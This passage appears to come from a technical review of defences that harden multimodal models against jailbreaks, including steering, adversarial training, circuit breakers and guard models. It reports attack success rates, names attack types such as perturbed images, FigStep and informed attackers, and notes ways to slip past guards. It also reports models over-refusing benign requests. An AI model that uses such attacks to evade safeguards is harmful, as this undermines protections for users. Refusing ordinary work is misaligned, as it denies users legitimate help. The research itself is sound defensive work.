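These results are relevant to whether a defence built from text can work on another modality, because MARS takes its direction, reference points and layer scores from text, and the only images it needs are meaningless coloured ones. It therefore comes close to the strongest of the four senses of "modality-agnostic", at least for images and video. D'Incà and colleagues did not test speech, for which a developer would presumably need neutral recordings.

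However, the transfer is uneven. InternVL 3.5 still answered 88% of the video attacks. SASA, a competing method that trains a classifier on harmful multimodal examples, raised InternVL's refusal rate to 76.9%. But SASA also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe images, so training on multimodal data does not guarantee a better balance between refusing harmful inputs and accepting safe ones.

A model that rarely refuses one kind of benign input may still refuse others too often. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe photographs but lost 12.6 points on MMMU, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. One possible reason is that random colours represent photographs better than they represent the charts and diagrams in exam questions, but the researchers did not test this.

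Centring made Qwen3-VL refuse fewer safe images, down from 14.8% to 2.2%, but also fewer unsafe ones, down from 97.9% to 78.5%. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128. Removing the ReLU barely changed refusals but lowered InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, from 36.5% to 34.6%.

MARS can also restore refusals that a change of wording has suppressed. On HADES, a set of harmful images with text cues, InternVL 3.5 refused 76.6% of requests when the accompanying prompt was openly harmful, but only 16.7% when D'Incà and colleagues used a neutral prompt that referred to the activity in the image. MARS raised that rate to 88.3%. It also raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate on HADES by 32 percentage points, although the model had refused only 33 of the 100 malicious texts used to compute its direction.

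### ReGap and ShiftDC: undoing the shift between modalities

MARS pushes a state towards refusal. ReGap, by Guo and colleagues, instead subtracts the drift that modality causes and relies on the model's later layers to refuse. ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues, 2025) corrects a different part of the shift between modalities.

In the invented example used earlier to compare the accounts of drift, a harmful picture was at (9, 6) and its text version at (10, 0). The first coordinate is the position along the refusal direction, and the second is at right angles to it. ShiftDC compares the two versions and removes the shift along the refusal direction, which moves the picture to (10, 6). ReGap reduces the second coordinate, which moves the picture towards (9, 0). ShiftDC needs a text counterpart for every input it corrects, so Guo and colleagues generated captions or descriptions of the audio where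 necessary. ReGap instead uses one average drift vector, g, computed in advance.

ReGap works in three steps. It first runs the input through the model up to a diagnostic layer, usually in the middle or later part. It then repeats this run while subtracting 0.1g in the earlier layers, and measures how far the state at the diagnostic layer has moved towards refusal:

S = (h_probe·r − h_original·r) / ‖r‖

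Here r is the refusal direction, and Guo and colleagues call S the self-rectification score. Finally, ReGap processes the whole input again, subtracting λ₁g at every layer if S exceeds a threshold and a smaller amount, λ₂g, otherwise. It makes no changes while the model writes its answer.

Suppose the probe moves a harmful request from 2.0 to 2.6 along r and a benign one from 2.0 to 2.1. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 would give only the harmful request the stronger correction. The method relies on this difference between harmful and benign inputs. All nine published thresholds are negative, so an input can qualify for the stronger correction even if the probe moves it slightly away from refusal.

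The table gives attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench. "Mixed" inputs combine several modalities, and the average also includes a category that pairs audio with text.

| Model | Defence | Images | Speech | Mixed | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 82.1% | 56.6% | 43.0% | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| | ShiftDC | 53.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 44.4% | 33.1% |
| | ReGap | 17.1% | 8.9% | 25.8% | 34.0% | 20.8% |
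| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 86.4% | 57.6% | 24.0% | 72.6% | 64.1% |
| | ShiftDC | 70.7% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 76.4% | 47.1% |
| | ReGap | 30.6% | 14.2% | 9.1% | 63.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 83.8% | 20.8% | 12.6% | 74.4% | 54.5% |
| | ShiftDC | 54.1% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 29.2% |
| | ReGap | 48.5% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

ReGap had the lowest average attack success rate on every model, though it beat ShiftDC by less than two points on Qwen3-Omni. ShiftDC did better on mixed inputs for all three models and on speech for two. ReGap hardly helped MiniCPM-o-4.5 with video, where 63% of attacks still succeeded.

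ShiftDC succeeded with speech but made the models much worse at answering questions about audio. On MMAU, a test of this ability, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 3.2%, and MiniCPM-o-4.5's fell from 76.2% to 29.2%. With ReGap, both models' accuracy rose by less than a point. Guo and colleagues suggest that ShiftDC makes the models produce unstable or meaningless text. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, it is at least as plausible that accuracy fell because the model refused most audio. ShiftDC cut its attack success rate to 6.6% on AudioJailBench, a set of spoken jailbreaks on which any answer other than a refusal counts as a success, so the model must have refused about 93% of those inputs. These results also come from a competing team's version of ShiftDC, so the original may perform better.

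ReGap's main test may overstate how well it works, because Guo and colleagues estimated the drift vector on part of the same benchmark. They used 472 of the 972 harmful intents in Omni-SafetyBench for calibration and the other 500 for testing, so the test requests were new but had been turned into images, speech and video in the same ways. Other benchmarks test transfer better. On AudioJailBench, ReGap lowered the attack success rate for all three models, from 26–50% to 9–17%. On MM-SafetyBench, it lowered the rate from 76.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but only from 69.8% to 65.4% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

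The thresholds and strengths also differ by model and modality, and some strengths are hard to reconcile with the results. For audio with text on MiniCPM-o-4.5, the published "strong" correction is 0.00 and the weak one is −0.10, which would add drift. Guo and colleagues report that the score selects the strong setting for 99% of harmful inputs in this category. ReGap should therefore leave nearly all of them unchanged, yet the attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Rounding may hide a small positive value, or one of the figures may be wrong. As published, this result does not support the claim that removing drift restores refusal.

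ReGap's extra runs raised the average time per request on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds. On Qwen3-Omni, the time fell from 6.07 to 3.90 seconds, probably because refusals are shorter than full answers.

### OmniSteer: learning how hard to push

OmniSteer, the method by Wang and colleagues, returns to adding a refusal vector but trains small networks to choose the strength. It first combines the refusal vectors v₁, …, vₘ from different modalities, using singular value decomposition (SVD). This finds the direction u, of length 1, that maximises

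Σᵢ (u·vᵢ)²

For example, suppose the vector for text is (3, 1) and the one for images is (3, −1). The sum is 18 for u = (1, 0) and 2 for u = (0, 1), and (1, 0) is the best direction. It keeps the part common to both modalities and removes the difference between them. Squaring gives longer vectors more influence, so complete requests count for more than split requests, whose vectors are shorter, even though the model handles split requests worst.

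The shared vector offered only a small advantage over the text vector in the fixed-strength test. At a strength of 0.1, the model accepted 46.2% of benign requests with the shared vector, compared with 38.8% with the text vector. At 0.02, the most useful strength, it accepted 93.7% with either vector, and it refused 92.4% of harmful requests with the shared vector, compared with 91.9% with the text vector. Most of the practical benefit must therefore come from the trained strengths.

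OmniSteer adds a two-layer network, called an adapter, at each layer it steers. The adapter reads the hidden state and outputs a strength α, which multiplies the shared vector. With h′ as the steered state, training minimises

- for harmful inputs: max(0, τ₊ − h′·u) + λ₁|α|
- for benign inputs: max(0, τ₋ + h′·u) + λ₂|α|

If τ₊ is 5, a harmful input that projects at 3 after steering adds a penalty of 2, and one at 6 adds none. If τ₋ is 1, a benign input at 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and one at −2 adds none. The terms in |α| discourage unnecessary steering. The training data included harmful and benign examples and covered text, speech, text with images, and text with video.

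Across three models and nine tests, OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%, while average acceptance of benign inputs fell from 85.9% to 83.2%. The drop in acceptance was larger on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 85.7% to 77.2% for text and from 86.0% to 76.0% for speech. This model had refused many harmful requests in those modalities before steering, so its refusal rate had less room to rise.

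Training the adapters on some combinations of modalities did not always raise refusal rates for others. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's refusal rate for requests that combined text, images and audio rose from 52.5% to 99.9%, although the adapters had not been trained on all three together. For the same combination, MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate rose only from 25.5% to 40.9%. Its refusal rate for requests that combined text, video and audio fell from 58.4% to 54.9%.

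The tests with three modalities contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OmniBench is a partial check because its harmless questions also combine text, images and audio. Accuracy on OmniBench changed by at most about two points on any model, which rules out blanket refusal. Wang and colleagues also tested Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions before and after the request. It raised the average refusal rate to 85.2% but lowered OmniBench accuracy by about eight points. Self-Reminder still beat OmniSteer on some text tests, so trained steering is not always better than a prompt.

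### Null-space steering: protecting benign inputs by construction

A developer can also design the correction so that it cannot move a chosen set of benign inputs. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, do this with a method called NullSteer. They collect hidden states from benign image-text pairs and find the null space of this collection, which consists of all directions at right angles to every collected state. A matrix P keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. The correction is

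h′ = h + λMPh

where M is a matrix fitted to turn what remains into a shift towards refusal. If h is one of the benign samples, Ph is zero, so h does not change, whatever the values of M and λ.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the benign samples are (3, 0) and (5, 0). P deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. A malicious state at (4, 2) becomes (0, 2), which M turns into a shift towards refusal. A benign state at (4, 0) becomes (0, 0), so it gets no shift, even though it was not among the samples. But a new benign state at (4, 0.5) gets a quarter of the malicious state's shift. The guarantee therefore covers the samples and their weighted sums, not every benign input. It is also approximate in practice, because in Zhu and colleagues' method P also keeps directions in which benign states vary very slightly.

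Usefulness stopped improving after about eight benign samples. Eight vectors span at most eight of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why ordinary inputs stay nearly unchanged. Part of the reason may be that M, as fitted, responds only to directions that appear in the malicious examples, and an ordinary input may have little in common with those.

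One of the published formulas also seems to contain an error, possibly a missing minus sign. M is meant to suppress features that contribute to jailbreaks, but the term for this rewards corrections that resemble those features.

The main tests paired adversarially perturbed images with harmful text. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, NullSteer reduced the attack success rate from 53.6% to 7.3% on MiniGPT-4, from 76.4% to 13.3% on Qwen2-VL and from 53.6% to 10.3% on LLaVA-1.5. ASTRA, an earlier steering method without the null-space constraint, reduced the rates to 9.1%, 15.5% and 12.4%, so most of the protection does not depend on the constraint.

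Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the steering vectors and strengths. For perturbations of up to 64 brightness levels on MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate was 49.1% without a defence. With NullSteer, it was 13.6% for ordinary attacks and 19.3% for informed ones. Guo and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work, but suggest that they might look for inputs that do not trigger ReGap's score.

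### What the corrections require and what they cost

The table gives results from each method's developers' own tests, except for ShiftDC, whose figures come from Guo and colleagues. The benign inputs differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Harmful multimodal examples used | Inputs tested | Effect on benign requests | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | None | Images, video | Refuses 0.6–10.3% of safe images | MMMU steady on four models, 12.6 points lower on one |
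| ReGap | 472 intents in many forms | Images, speech, video, mixtures | Not measured directly | OmniBench 0.8–2.4 points higher |
| ShiftDC | Examples for setting the strength | Images, speech, video, mixtures | Not measured directly | MMAU 6–63 points lower |
| OmniSteer | Training sets in four combinations | Text, images, speech, video, mixtures | Accepts 83.2% on average, down from 85.9% | OmniBench within about 2 points |
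| NullSteer | 16 perturbed images, paired with prompts | Perturbed images | XSTest score 0.2–0.9 points higher | MM-Vet between 1.4 points lower and 1.7 higher |

Operators can use MARS without harmful images or recordings, but it has not been tested on speech. ReGap and OmniSteer cover speech but need harmful examples in the modalities they protect, which a text-based defence was meant to make unnecessary.

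The tests of over-refusal are weaker than the tests of safety. XSTest, which Zhu and colleagues used, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, but only in text. MARS's safe images are for captioning, and most benchmarks of general ability ask clearly harmless questions. A steered model could pass all of these and still refuse to explain a photo of a medicine label or identify a knife in a museum display. For users who often ask about such subjects, the over-refusal figures are best read as lower bounds.

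### How specific is a refusal direction?

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. If someone asks what a person in a photo had for breakfast, a good model says that the picture doesn't show it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal et al., 2026) studies such refusals and raises the question of whether steering strengthens a judgement about harm or just a general tendency to decline.

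Suresh and colleagues computed a direction from harmless questions whose answers were not in the picture. After matching the answered and refused questions by type, they subtracted the average hidden state for the answered questions from the average for the refused ones. They designed two controls that use the same layer and strength. The first, a random direction of equal length, tests whether any disturbance of that size makes the model refuse. The second, a direction computed after shuffling the labels "answered" and "refused" within each question type, tests whether the difference between any two similar groups would have the same effect. A real refusal direction should cause clearly more refusals than either control.

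They report that steering along their direction changed refusals less than further training did, but that the effect carried over to prompts with different instructions. They found no sign of blanket refusal on answerable requests and no detectable drop in performance on MMMU. A refusal direction can evidently come from harmless examples.

This complicates the results for MARS, whose direction mixes harmfulness with the decision to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues also count any answer containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, so "I cannot tell from this image" would count as a safety success on an unsafe picture. Suresh and colleagues instead used a language model to sort refusals into those based on evidence, those based on safety and those with no clear reason. Labeling MARS's answers this way would show how many of its refusals concern harm, and whether Qwen3.5's losses on MMMU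 come from false claims that the picture lacks information.

Prompting experiments give some evidence that models' reasons for refusing are partly separate. Prompting models to refuse when the picture lacked evidence raised their refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 19 to 45 percentage points. Prompting them to refuse only harmful requests changed this rate by −2 to +13 points. The 13-point increase was in InternVL3-2B, the smallest model tested, which refused more harmless questions despite being instructed to answer them normally.

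The tests of MARS, ReGap, OmniSteer and NullSteer described above compare each method with other defences or with versions of itself, not with random directions. For MARS, the control would be a random step of length r at the same layer, applied to the same images. If that step also produced many refusals, the improvement would come more from the size of the disturbance than from a refusal direction shared between text and images.

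## Can training in the shared layers protect against attacks through every input type?

A developer can change the weights of the projector and the backbone so that the model itself refuses attacks, instead of steering its hidden states. This adds no computation when the model runs. It may also protect a model whose weights attackers have, since there is no separate component for them to switch off. Inputs of every type pass through the backbone, so training the backbone against attacks through one type might also protect against attacks through the others.

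### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the answer the model should give, such as a refusal, and δ is a perturbation from an allowed set. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss L most. The outer step keeps that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

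Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on unaltered inputs and 5.0 under the worst perturbation, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would lead to the first set and adversarial training to the second. Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on ordinary inputs, and here the loss on them rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

The allowed set normally belongs to one modality, so a developer who wants to train against both perturbed images and altered text needs two inner searches. The image search has to run the image encoder at every step, and the text search has to try real tokens. But the backbone receives only vectors, whether the input is an image or text. Let R be a set of vector sequences that includes everything perturbed images and altered texts can produce. The worst image and the worst text can then do no more damage than the worst member of R, so a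 single search over R could prepare the model for both. The same argument extends to speech.

The shortcut may make the model less useful for no benefit by training it to resist the many vectors in R that no input can produce, such as points between two words. A practical search also starts from particular vectors and takes a limited number of steps, so it covers only part of R. Real images or recordings may lie outside that part. In models like Qwen3-VL, which add image features to deeper layers, perturbing the backbone's input also doesn't imitate those features directly.

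### SafeMLLM

SafeMLLM, from *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), moves the search for attacks during training into the embeddings. It places eight adjustable vectors before a harmful written question and eight after it. The first eight stand in for an adversarial image, which normally comes before the text, and the last eight stand in for an adversarial string at the end of the prompt. The harmful part of the training data contains no images.

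For each question, GPT-4 Turbo writes the opening of a compliant answer, c, and a refusal, r. The inner step starts from word embeddings and adjusts the 16 vectors 40 times to make the model favour c over r. The outer step then trains the model to do the opposite, by minimising

−log p(r) − λ log σ(log p(r) − log p(c))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The first term makes the refusal more probable, and the second makes it more probable than the compliant answer. If log p(r) is −10 and log p(c) is −12, the second term is 0.13 before weighting, compared with 2.13 if the two values are swapped. Yin and colleagues also add an ordinary training loss on harmless questions about pictures.

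The outer step updates the projector and the backbone through LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The image encoder stays fixed. Training used 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless image-question pairs, and took about four hours on one A100 processor.

The table shows average attack success rates for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. R2D2 and CAT are adversarial training methods for language models. R2D2 trains against altered tokens, and CAT trains against altered word embeddings. Yin and colleagues applied these methods to the backbone alone, then reconnected the image encoder and projector.

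| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image (ImgJP) | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Perturbed image (VAA) | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Readable jailbreak text (AutoDAN) | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| Request written in a picture (FigStep) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Picture with harmful keywords (MM-SafetyBench) | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

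The first four tests were demanding for the defense because the attacker had access to the trained model's weights. In three of those four, however, a single image or string had to work on every question, which is harder for an attacker than tailoring one to each. The tests were also small. FigStep used 50 requests, and 50 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

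Eight vectors seem to be enough against this type of attack, even though LLaVA represents a picture with 576. When Yin and colleagues perturbed a real image in the inner step instead, ImgJP succeeded 5% of the time on the smaller LLaVA, compared with 6% for SafeMLLM. It never succeeded on the larger LLaVA with either method. Each round of training on the larger model took 264 seconds with a real image and 39 seconds with the eight vectors. A third version used latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden states at several depths of the backbone. It did slightly worse, with ImgJP succeeding 10% of the time on the smaller model and 3% on the larger one.

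The position of the vectors matters more for some models than for others. Without the eight vectors before the question, ImgJP's success rate rose from zero to 23% on the larger InstructBLIP and to 5% on the larger MiniGPT-4. These rates were still far below the 85% and 65% on the undefended models, so training against perturbations that followed the text provided most of the protection.

SafeMLLM had little effect on general ability, changing overall MM-Vet scores by between −0.7 and +3.5 points across the six models. But MM-Vet scores for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5 on the smaller InstructBLIP and from 14.2 to 9.3 on the larger MiniGPT-4. A model that reads poorly is less likely to follow harmful requests written in images, so some of the protection against FigStep on these two models may come from lost reading ability. Lost reading ability can't explain the results on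 LLaVA, which read as well as before and refused every FigStep request.

The harmless training pairs are essential for preserving the quality of ordinary answers. When Yin and colleagues left them out, that quality fell from about 7 to about 2 on a ten-point scale for two of the three models tested. One model refused to count the sinks in a photo of a bathroom, saying it could not support unsafe behaviour.

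In those training pairs, every harmless question came with a picture and no harmful question did, so a model could partly learn to refuse text that arrives without a picture. The two usefulness tests would not reveal this because they consisted of questions about pictures. A test using harmless text-only requests, including some that sound dangerous, would reveal it.

SafeMLLM resisted harmful images without training on any, so for images it comes close to being "modality-agnostic" in the strongest sense. Yin and colleagues state that it covers only attacks through images and text and may be ineffective against attacks through audio or video.

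### ProEAT, later renamed E2AT

ProEAT perturbs real inputs instead of embeddings and then trains the layers that process them. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, began with the projector alone. For an image x and a perturbed copy x′, they minimise

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

where F(x) is the projector's output for the image. The inner step looks for the perturbation that makes this distance largest.

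On LLaVA-1.5, training the projector this way cut FigStep's success rate from 36% to 4%, and the success rate of attacks using pictures matched to a harmful question from 32% to 16%. Replacing the image encoder with a robust one lowered these rates only to 34% and 25%. Lu and colleagues conclude that training the projector improves robustness more than training the encoder.

The result for FigStep is puzzling, because its requests are in plain letters and involve no perturbation. The training loss may explain it. FARE, the method for robust image encoders described earlier, compares the new encoder's output for perturbed images with the original encoder's output, which stops the new encoder from discarding information. The loss above compares two outputs of the same projector, so a projector that produced identical vectors for every image would have zero loss. LLaVA's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench,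 a set of general questions about pictures, fell only from 55% to 53%, so the projector didn't discard that much information. It could still have lost enough fine detail to make small or dense writing unreadable, and the paper doesn't test reading separately.

The full method trains the projector and the backbone together. Its inner step perturbs the image and adds an optimised string to the text, and its outer step trains the model to refuse. Ordinary training continues alongside, and the method adjusts the balance between the two losses using their recent averages, M:

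w_adv = M_adv / (M_normal + M_adv)

If the adversarial loss has recently averaged 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the adversarial loss gets a weight of 0.75. The task the model is doing worse at therefore gets more weight in training.

Another term subtracts the losses of a reference model. Lu and colleagues intend it to keep the trained model's behaviour consistent. If the reference model stays fixed, its losses are constants, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the direction of the weight updates. So as published, the term would do little more than change the size of each update.

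Lu and colleagues tested ProEAT on five types of attack from JailBreakV-28K, three through text and two through images.

| Model | Average attack success | LLaVA-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.2% → 5.4% | 54.5% → 57.7% |
| Bunny | 26.6% → 0.2% | 55.4% → 54.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4% → 6.8% | 65.0% → 61.5% |

The figures for Bunny, a small vision-language model, appear to combine results from two stages of training. In a separate breakdown, accuracy was 54.7% after one pass through the data, but attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time on average. The attack success rate fell to 0.2% only after two or three passes, when accuracy was 52.7% or 51.3%. The training therefore probably reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by about three or four points, not one.

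The LLaVA figures also differ between two tables that appear to report the same set-up with the same accuracy. FigStep succeeds 18% of the time in one table and 7% in the other, while question-related pictures succeed 0% and 27% of the time. Differences of a few points between versions of ProEAT therefore mean little, including the finding that attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when training perturbed text as embeddings, compared with 7% when it used real tokens. Yin and colleagues instead found that CAT, which perturbs embeddings, beat R2D2, which perturbs tokens, on all six attacks.

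The dynamic weights have little visible effect on safety. After one pass on Bunny, the average attack success rate was 7% with them and 6% without, though accuracy was 2.4 points higher with them. The wording of the refusals mattered more. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA to give one fixed reply beginning "I'm sorry", it learned quickly but often refused legitimate questions, and accuracy dropped to 50.5%. Training on varied refusals written by GPT-4 avoided this.

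Three attacks run directly against the trained LLaVA succeeded in 2%, 8% and 8% of attempts, down from 68%, 98% and 100%. Lu and colleagues describe these attackers as fully aware of the defence.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training can prepare a model only for perturbations like those its inner search finds. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, don't need this search. They act on the hidden states that accompany a harmful answer, whatever input led to it, so they are a natural candidate for protecting several modalities at once.

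Training starts with two copies of a model, one of which stays fixed. Let h_old be a hidden state in the fixed copy and h_new the corresponding state in the copy being trained. The loss has two parts:

- for text with harmful answers: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))
- for harmless text: ‖h_new − h_old‖

If the two states for a harmful answer have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9. The penalty reaches zero once the states are at right angles. The model then no longer has the internal states it used to continue the harmful answer, so it typically stops or produces nonsense. The second part keeps harmless answers as they were.

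Zou and colleagues also reported that their procedure made attacks through perturbed images much less successful on LLaVA-NeXT. For that test, however, they added harmful examples with images to the training data. The result shows that the procedure works for images, but it doesn't show whether training on text alone would also work.

Circuit breakers also turned out to protect less than the first tests indicated. Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler made simple changes to the word-embedding attack that Zou and colleagues had used, and reached a 100% success rate against models with circuit breakers. Ordinary users cannot supply arbitrary embeddings, so this does not show that text or images could do the same. But the near-zero attack success rates for SafeMLLM and ProEAT also come from specific attacks with specific settings, and a stronger search could raise them too.

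### Training on text alone

Textual unlearning tries to remove a model's ability to give harmful answers, using only text. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues tested it on vision-language models in 2024. They minimised a loss of the form

−aL_harmful + bL_safe + cD

L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. L_safe is the loss on safe replies to the same questions. D measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, and a, b and c are weights. Without D, continually raising L_harmful could ruin the model.

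"Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?" reports that training vision-language models to unlearn harmful responses, using only text, reduced attack success rates to below 8% across six datasets. This held for text attacks and for attacks that combined text with images. Using multimodal training data did not help and took up to six times as much computation. If these results hold generally, developers could protect models against image-based attacks without collecting harmful images.

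Later results are less favourable. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, text-only safety training worked well when the questions revealed the harm. It helped much less than training with pictures on VLSBench, where the harm depends on the picture. Text-only training can teach a model to refuse what it already recognises as harmful, but it includes no examples of innocent questions that become dangerous when paired with certain pictures.

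R2D2 and CAT provide a second test because they train only the language model. Both reduced the average success rate of every image attack in the table above, so the protection does transfer, though unevenly. CAT cut the success rate of ImgJP from 67% to 6.5% on average for the two LLaVA models, but only from 65% to 50% for the larger MiniGPT-4. Both methods also did worse than SafeMLLM on text attacks, so part of their disadvantage on image attacks may come from weaker training rather than the lack of images.

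Lu and colleagues' tests on Bunny allow a comparison in both directions, because the inner step perturbed only the text in one test and only the image in another. All training examples included an image, so neither test used strictly text-only training. The table gives attack success rates after one pass through the data.

| Attack | No defence | Text perturbed | Image perturbed | Both perturbed |
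|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (text) | 23% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Persuasion (text) | 7% | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| Template (text) | 46% | 45% | 7% | 2% |
| FigStep (image) | 42% | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| Question-related picture (image) | 15% | 14% | 0% | 2% |

Training on perturbed images protected the model against two of the three text attacks, while training on perturbed text protected it against none. A likely reason is that the text perturbations were too weak to teach the model much. Ten search steps can change an image's pixels a great deal, but they are few when each has to choose real tokens. These results fit the argument for searching over continuous vectors even when the goal is to defend against text attacks, though single runs on one small model can't settle it.

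### Image safety data, speech and video

Most developers make vision-language models safer with ordinary safety training, which has no inner search. Guo and colleagues, who developed ReGap, tried two such methods on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. VLGuard-SFT trains a model to imitate safe responses to questions about pictures. SPA-VL-DPO trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Both use only images and text, so the speech and video results show whether the training transfers to modalities without safety data. The table gives attack success rates.

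| Input | No defence | VLGuard-SFT | SPA-VL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1% | 34.1% | 63.2% |
| Speech | 56.6% | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Audio with text | 48.8% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
| Mixed | 43.0% | 19.2% | 34.2% |
| Video | 65.6% | 72.8% | 88.6% |
| Average | 65.7% | 36.1% | 56.2% |

The averages don't show the rise in attacks through video. They also favour methods that train on images, because the published figures are consistent with an average over seven test sets, three of which consist of images. With equal weight for each of the five input types, the average falls from 59.2% to 36.9% with VLGuard-SFT and only to 53.4% with SPA-VL-DPO.

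Safety training on pictures with VLGuard-SFT evidently gave some protection against attacks through speech but not through video, even though video consists of images and speech uses a different encoder. It reduced successful speech attacks by about a third, and on a separate set of spoken jailbreaks it cut the success rate from 49.6% to 20.8%. Whether two input types share an encoder is therefore a poor guide to whether safety training will transfer between them.

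Measurements by Wang and colleagues on a larger version of the same model suggest one reason. In that model, the refusal vector for speech was closer to the text vector than the video vector was. If training on images and text strengthens the refusals the model learned from text, it would protect better against attacks through speech than through video. But nobody has compared these vectors before and after safety training, and this explanation would also have to account for the drop in attack success for still images.

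Part of the rise may come from the scoring, which leaves out requests the model didn't understand and counts any other answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Suppose a model understands 100 videos and refuses 34, which gives an attack success rate of 66%. If training helps it understand 200 videos and it refuses 54, the rate rises to 73%, even though the model refuses more requests than before.

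The scoring particularly disadvantages SPA-VL-DPO. Guo and colleagues trained their version to prefer harmless, informative answers over plain refusals. A model that learned this preference well might answer a harmful request with safe advice, which would count as a successful attack. But the same scoring was used for images and speech, where attack success rates fell, so it can't by itself explain the contrast with video.

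Guo and colleagues also trained each method in a single pass on 1,000 examples, while the full SPA-VL collection has more than 100,000. With 500 video requests, the 7-point rise for VLGuard-SFT could be partly chance, but the 23-point rise for SPA-VL-DPO is far too large to be explained by chance. Both results come from one small model, and larger training sets might change them.

The effects on general ability were mixed. Accuracy on OmniBench rose from 32.4% to 45.6% with VLGuard-SFT and fell to 26.6% with SPA-VL-DPO, while accuracy on audio questions fell by about two points with each. The rise may be due more to format than to understanding, because the scoring software marks an answer wrong if it can't identify the model's chosen option, and fine-tuning on short answers could make the choice clearer.

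Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training depends on good data for every modality and combination of modalities, and that its protection is less stable for audio with text. The video results support the claim about data, but their figures are evidence against the claim about stability. VLGuard-SFT reduced successful attacks through audio with text by 57%, nearly as much as for images and far more than for speech alone. It also did better than ReGap on audio with text and on mixed inputs, although ReGap's calibration included examples of these and VLGuard-SFT's training did not.

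## Do separate guard models that accept every input type do better?

A developer can run a second model, called a guard model, beside the protected model without changing the protected model or reading its hidden states. The guard reads the user's input, the finished answer or both, and classifies what it reads as safe or unsafe. Recent guards accept text, images, audio and video. They are usually built from an omni-modal model such as Qwen2.5-Omni, so they also depend on a shared representation space, but this space is separate from the protected model's and developers can train it to judge harm.

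### Guards compared with probes

Unlike a probe, a guard needs no access to the protected model's internals, so API customers can run one. It can also output the type of harm and a written explanation of its verdict that a human moderator can check, while a probe returns only a score.

A probe adds almost no delay, but a separate guard has to process the whole input again. Some guards also generate an explanation, token by token. GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard from 2026, generates about 177 tokens per input, which would take about 1.8 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

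The guard may also interpret an input differently from the model it protects, for example because it is smaller, samples fewer frames of a video or cannot decode a cipher that the protected model decodes easily. An attacker then needs only an input that the protected model interprets correctly and the guard does not. A probe can also misjudge an input, but it uses the protected model's own representation of that input.

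A model can judge harm by writing a verdict or through a classifier on its hidden states. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on text in *LLM Safety From Within*. They selected the units in each layer of a general language model that best predicted harm, and trained a small classifier on them. They then compared it with guards that other developers had fine-tuned from the same language models to write verdicts. The classifier's average F1 was 86.7% against 83.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 86.3% against 77.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. It was trained on examples from the same seven collections as the tests, which probably helped, but it also did better on a collection it was not trained on. At least for text, a written verdict seems to leave some of the model's knowledge unused.

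### Guards that explain their verdicts

The guard model *OmniGuard* generates a verdict, a category of harm and a short critique. The hidden-state classifier is also called OmniGuard, so the text below uses its other name, MultiGuard.

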